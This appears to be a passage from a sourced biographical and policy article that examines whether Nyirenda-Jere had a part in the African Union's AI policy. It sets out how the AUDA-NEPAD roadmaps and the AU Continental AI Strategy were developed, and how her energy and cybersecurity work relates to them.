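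The principle is easier to accept than to apply. A conversation in a shop usually leaves no record, whereas an online shop routinely records what its visitors do. Equal privacy online would therefore require rules on what data companies and governments may collect and how long they may keep it. Her 5Rights essay had already suggested something similar.

She has also held several outside positions, mostly in cybersecurity. Her GFCE profile and the one from RUSI between them list five, without dates:

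- **GFCE Foundation:** board member. The foundation dates from December 2019 and allows the forum to raise money from several donors.
- **RUSI:** advisory board member of its Global Partnership for Responsible Cyber Behaviour.
- **Global Cyber Alliance:** strategic adviser to this non-profit, which works to reduce online security risks.
- **5Rights Foundation:** former trustee. Both profiles use the word "former", so she has since left the post.
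- **Network of African Women in Cybersecurity:** founding member. The network also took part in the coordination committee's 2022 meeting in Accra.

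## Her documented part in African Union AI policy

No available source shows that Nyirenda-Jere led or helped to write the African Union's AI policy. Two bodies developed that policy largely separately. AUDA-NEPAD produced a white paper and a draft roadmap through an expert panel while she was a division head there, and a final roadmap after she had left. The AU Commission coordinated the Continental AI Strategy, which the AU's Executive Council adopted in July 2024. Both bodies published the names of contributors, and hers is not among them.

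### AUDA-NEPAD's white paper and roadmaps

AUDA-NEPAD's AI papers came from the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET), which advises African governments on how to use and regulate new technology. Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, then chairperson of the AU Commission, appointed ten experts to the panel in December 2016, after the AU's committee on education, science and technology asked for such advice. Yaye Kène Gassama of Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar chairs the panel, and several of its members work in medical research or biotechnology.

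AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa* (2024) is a white paper that offers governments non-binding policy options. It is dated June 2023, though Digital Watch lists it under April 2024. AUDA-NEPAD urged every country to adopt a national AI strategy and strong data protection laws. It also proposed an African AI research institute and an AU fund of about $100 million over five years, with 70% for start-ups and 30% for research.

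In February 2024 AUDA-NEPAD (2024) turned the same ideas into a draft roadmap for 2024 to 2033. It was subtitled as a contribution towards an AU strategy, which did not yet exist. According to a notice inside, the findings were work in progress and the views were the authors' own, not necessarily those of the agency or member states. The draft's six themes were skills, infrastructure and data, laws and policies, economic conditions, partnerships, and monitoring. On energy, it recommended that countries measure their data centres' power use and build some centres jointly.

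Canada's International Development Research Centre supported the white paper and roadmap, according to the centre's *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*. Both documents called for a single strategy for the continent.

The final version, AUDA-NEPAD's *AI Roadmap for Africa 2025 2030*, dates from February 2025. AUDA-NEPAD presented it as a practical companion to the strategy the AU had already adopted. The plan for 2025–2027 is to set up rules and institutions, train people and run pilot projects. From 2028 to 2030, countries would extend AI to more parts of the economy. AUDA-NEPAD also wants an AU investment fund for AI, an advisory council on AI governance and a dashboard that tracks each country's progress.

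All three documents list the same panel and the same 27 researchers, including Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Chinasa T. Okolo, who was at Cornell University and later the Brookings Institution. The panel's secretariat changed, but Barbara Glover and Chifundo Kungade of AUDA-NEPAD and Gaokgakala Daniel Lemmenyane of the AU Commission served on it throughout. Aggrey Ambali and Justina Dugbazah, also of AUDA-NEPAD, served on it for the white paper and the draft roadmap, and Maria Stella Namyalo had joined by 2025.

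AUDA-NEPAD calls both the white paper and the 2025 roadmap "this Continental Strategy" in their opening pages. A reader could therefore mistake either paper for the strategy that the AU adopted, and conclude that AUDA-NEPAD, and so its senior staff, wrote that strategy.

### The Continental AI Strategy

The adopted strategy began in 2019, when the AU's ministers for communication and ICT met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and asked member states to form a working group on AI. The group was to study a common African position, a training framework for the continent and a think tank to assess projects. In November 2023 the ministers approved a conceptual framework in Addis Ababa, and the Executive Council then told the AU Commission to speed up work on a full strategy.

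The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 and had the African Union's *Draft Continental AI Strategy* (2024) ready for validation in May. The Executive Council adopted the final text at its Accra session on 18–19 July, eight months after the ministers approved the outline.

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has 15 action areas and gives priority to farming, health and education. The AU advises governments to regulate AI first through existing laws, such as those on data protection, consumer rights and competition. They should then look for gaps, for instance in the approval of AI medical devices or the protection of gig workers, and write national strategies after public consultation. The AU also proposes an independent continental ethics board to review plans for large new AI systems that could significantly affect African societies.

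The African Union's economic case for AI is thin, and the AU acknowledges that evidence on AI's effects in Africa is lacking. The AU starts from an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.2 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. Africa would gain $110 billion to $220 billion a year if it captured 5% of that, but the AU gives no reason to expect that share.

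In the acknowledgements, the AU credits the leadership of Amani Abou-Zeid, then its Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy. It also names Kamugisha Kazaura, who directed the department, and Waleed Hamdi, who headed its Information Society Division. Souhila Amazouz, a senior digital policy officer, oversaw coordination of the technical team, and UNESCO gave technical support. Three AUDA-NEPAD staff contributed: Lukovi Seke, Kudakwashe Dandajena and Mercy Fomundam. The acknowledgements do not give their divisions.

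The infrastructure and energy department later counted the strategy among its own successes of 2024, in the African Union's *AU Spotlight Infrastructure Newsletter*.

### How the two efforts fit together

AUDA-NEPAD had asked for a continental strategy and offered material for one, but the Commission developed the strategy separately, with different people. Nobody is named in both the strategy's acknowledgements and the credits of the APET papers. The AU's review of earlier African work cites a 2021 report on AI by APET and AUDA-NEPAD but not the white paper. Ideas may still have passed between the two groups, because AUDA-NEPAD had a seat on the task force that guided the strategy.

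After the adoption, AUDA-NEPAD shortened its ten-year roadmap to end in 2030, in line with the strategy. In November 2024, people from both efforts spoke in a session on putting the AI strategy into practice at PIDA Week, an African infrastructure conference in Addis Ababa. The speaker list from PIDA (2024), the Programme for Infrastructure Development in Africa, includes Glover; William Wasswa, a biomedical engineer on the APET panel; and Eric Armel N'Doumba, whom the AU credits in the strategy as a member of its working group on AI.

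The plans still overlap. Both provide for an expert advisory body, an AI fund, an index of each country's readiness for AI, and an online dashboard. Unless the Commission and AUDA-NEPAD agree on who runs each of these, governments could have to report the same progress twice.

### Evidence for and against a role in AI policy

The strategy's acknowledgements don't mention Nyirenda-Jere, which is some evidence that she didn't lead the work. They name more than 40 people, from a commissioner to individual officers, including the head of the Commission division responsible. If a division head at AUDA-NEPAD had led the work, the AU would probably have named her too.

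However, such lists are incomplete, as the AU also thanks unnamed experts from member states and AU institutions. Glover is missing from the strategy's acknowledgements too, yet a moderator at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum introduced her as "centrally involved with the development of AI policy on the continent" (IGF transcript, *Open-source AI as a Catalyst for Africa's Digital Economy*, 2025). The APET papers support that description of Glover, but no comparable document supports a similar one of Nyirenda-Jere.

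AUDA-NEPAD's structure may explain why Nyirenda-Jere had no part in the APET papers. Since at least 2015 she had worked in regional integration, infrastructure and trade, one of the agency's four programme portfolios. APET probably belongs to the portfolio for industrialisation, science, technology and innovation, since the AU's science committee requested it.

The Continental AI Strategy was closer to her field. The ICT ministers who approved its outline probably adopted her committee's cyber agenda at the same meeting. One of the three AUDA-NEPAD contributors to the strategy may have worked in her division, or she may have commented on drafts inside the agency. No source confirms either possibility or shows that she joined the ministers' discussion of AI.

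On 22 October 2024 the Africa-EU Energy Partnership (2024), a forum for energy talks between the two continents, announced her appointment as head of its secretariat. She succeeded Johan van den Berg, and the post moved from Bonn to Addis Ababa. AUDA-NEPAD published its final roadmap four months later, so she had no role in it as a serving division head.

The following month, PIDA introduced her as someone who had "previously led" AUDA-NEPAD initiatives. It named the PIDA programme itself, which her other profiles do not mention, and a master plan for the continent's power system. The undated RUSI profile that presents her as head of the Economic Integration Division is therefore out of date. Her departure probably explains why Armien Chad Henricks held the agency's infrastructure title in 2026.

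At PIDA Week she was listed for a session on attracting investment to African infrastructure through Global Gateway, the EU's overseas investment programme. She was not among the speakers listed for the AI session.

APET held its second statutory meeting of 2024 in Nyirenda-Jere's home country, in Lilongwe, Malawi, on 2–3 September, a few weeks before she changed jobs. AUDA-NEPAD and AFIDEP, an African research institute, hosted the meeting, which covered health technologies, including AI, according to AFIDEP (2024). No source records her attending.

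### Her public statements

No speech, interview or article by Nyirenda-Jere about AI is known from 2026 or earlier. She may still have discussed the subject, since many conference panels are not transcribed.

Her known appearances in 2025 were about energy. On 26 January she moderated a discussion in Dar es Salaam among 14 senior African and European representatives on how to increase energy investment, according to the Africa-EU Energy Partnership's *AEEP high-level dialogue at sidelines of Africa Energy Summit* (2025). On 19 March she moderated a follow-up in Berlin on how public money and better policy could draw in private funding, according to the partnership's *AEEP gathers high level stakeholders in Berlin* (2025). Both meetings served the UN goal of affordable, clean energy for everyone. The published accounts do not include her own arguments.

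On 21 August 2024, while Nyirenda-Jere was still at AUDA-NEPAD, the agency's chief executive made its public case for AI at a digital policy summit in Addis Ababa. In her speech, *AI for Good in Africa*, Bekele-Thomas (2024) asked the audience to imagine an Africa where shared digital infrastructure lets information and ideas cross borders freely. This was the agency's position, and there is no evidence of whether Nyirenda-Jere agreed with it or contributed to the speech.

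### Where the strategy overlaps with her division's work

The AU treats electricity, internet connections, data and cybersecurity as conditions for using AI, and her division worked on all or most of these. The table lists the strategy's provisions beside her work, but any link between them is inferred from their subject matter.

| Need | Provision in the AI strategy | Related work by Nyirenda-Jere or her division |
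|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Renewable power for data centres, computers and broadband networks | Energy projects and the continental power master plan |
| Connectivity | Broadband, cloud services and more data centres | Cross-border ICT infrastructure |
| Data | National data strategies, shared regional data pools and rules for sending data across borders | Digitalisation, and her own writing on data protection |
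| Cybersecurity | Stronger national defences, training and cooperation between states | The AU-GFCE project and its coordination committee |

Electricity is the most basic of these needs. Data centres use large amounts of power for computing and cooling, but power cuts are common in most African countries, and operators often depend on generators. The African Union recommends looking to renewable sources, but its action list for data and computing includes no power projects, only research, data policy and forums to attract investment. The electricity would have to come from programmes such as the master plan she had led.

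Computing capacity is also scarce. By the AU's figures, Africa had about 97 of the world's 5,364 large data centres in 2023 (1.8%), and they met roughly a tenth of the continent's demand. Researchers could in principle use powerful computers abroad, but many lack the bandwidth. Internet use grew from 20% of Africans in 2015 to 40% in 2023, which the AU still considered too low to support AI development.

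The AU wants countries to upgrade their defences against attacks that use AI, and to develop tools for auditing and protecting information systems. The emergency response teams that her cyber project promoted could do some of this work. But response teams and power lines serve many purposes, so planning them does not make someone an author of AI policy.

### Who is carrying out the strategy

The AU Commission coordinates the work, but member states are mainly responsible for it, because the strategy takes effect largely through national policies. Only six countries had a stand-alone AI strategy when the AU adopted its own: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal.

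In the first phase, which covers 2025 and 2026, the Commission is supposed to help countries write national strategies, raise money, train officials and set up an AI advisory board. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028.

Lerato Mataboge has taken over Abou-Zeid's former post, which includes digital policy. The African Union's *Keynote Statement G20 Africa AI Summit*, an undated speech by the Commission's deputy chairperson, names Mataboge as Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy. The speech must date from after November 2024, when PIDA still listed her as a South African trade official.

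The offices behind the two earlier efforts were still active in 2025. At that year's Internet Governance Forum, a senior policy adviser from the Commission's Information Society Division spoke for the AU, and Glover took part online. It is unclear whether the same people were in charge by December 2026 or how much of the first phase the Commission had completed.
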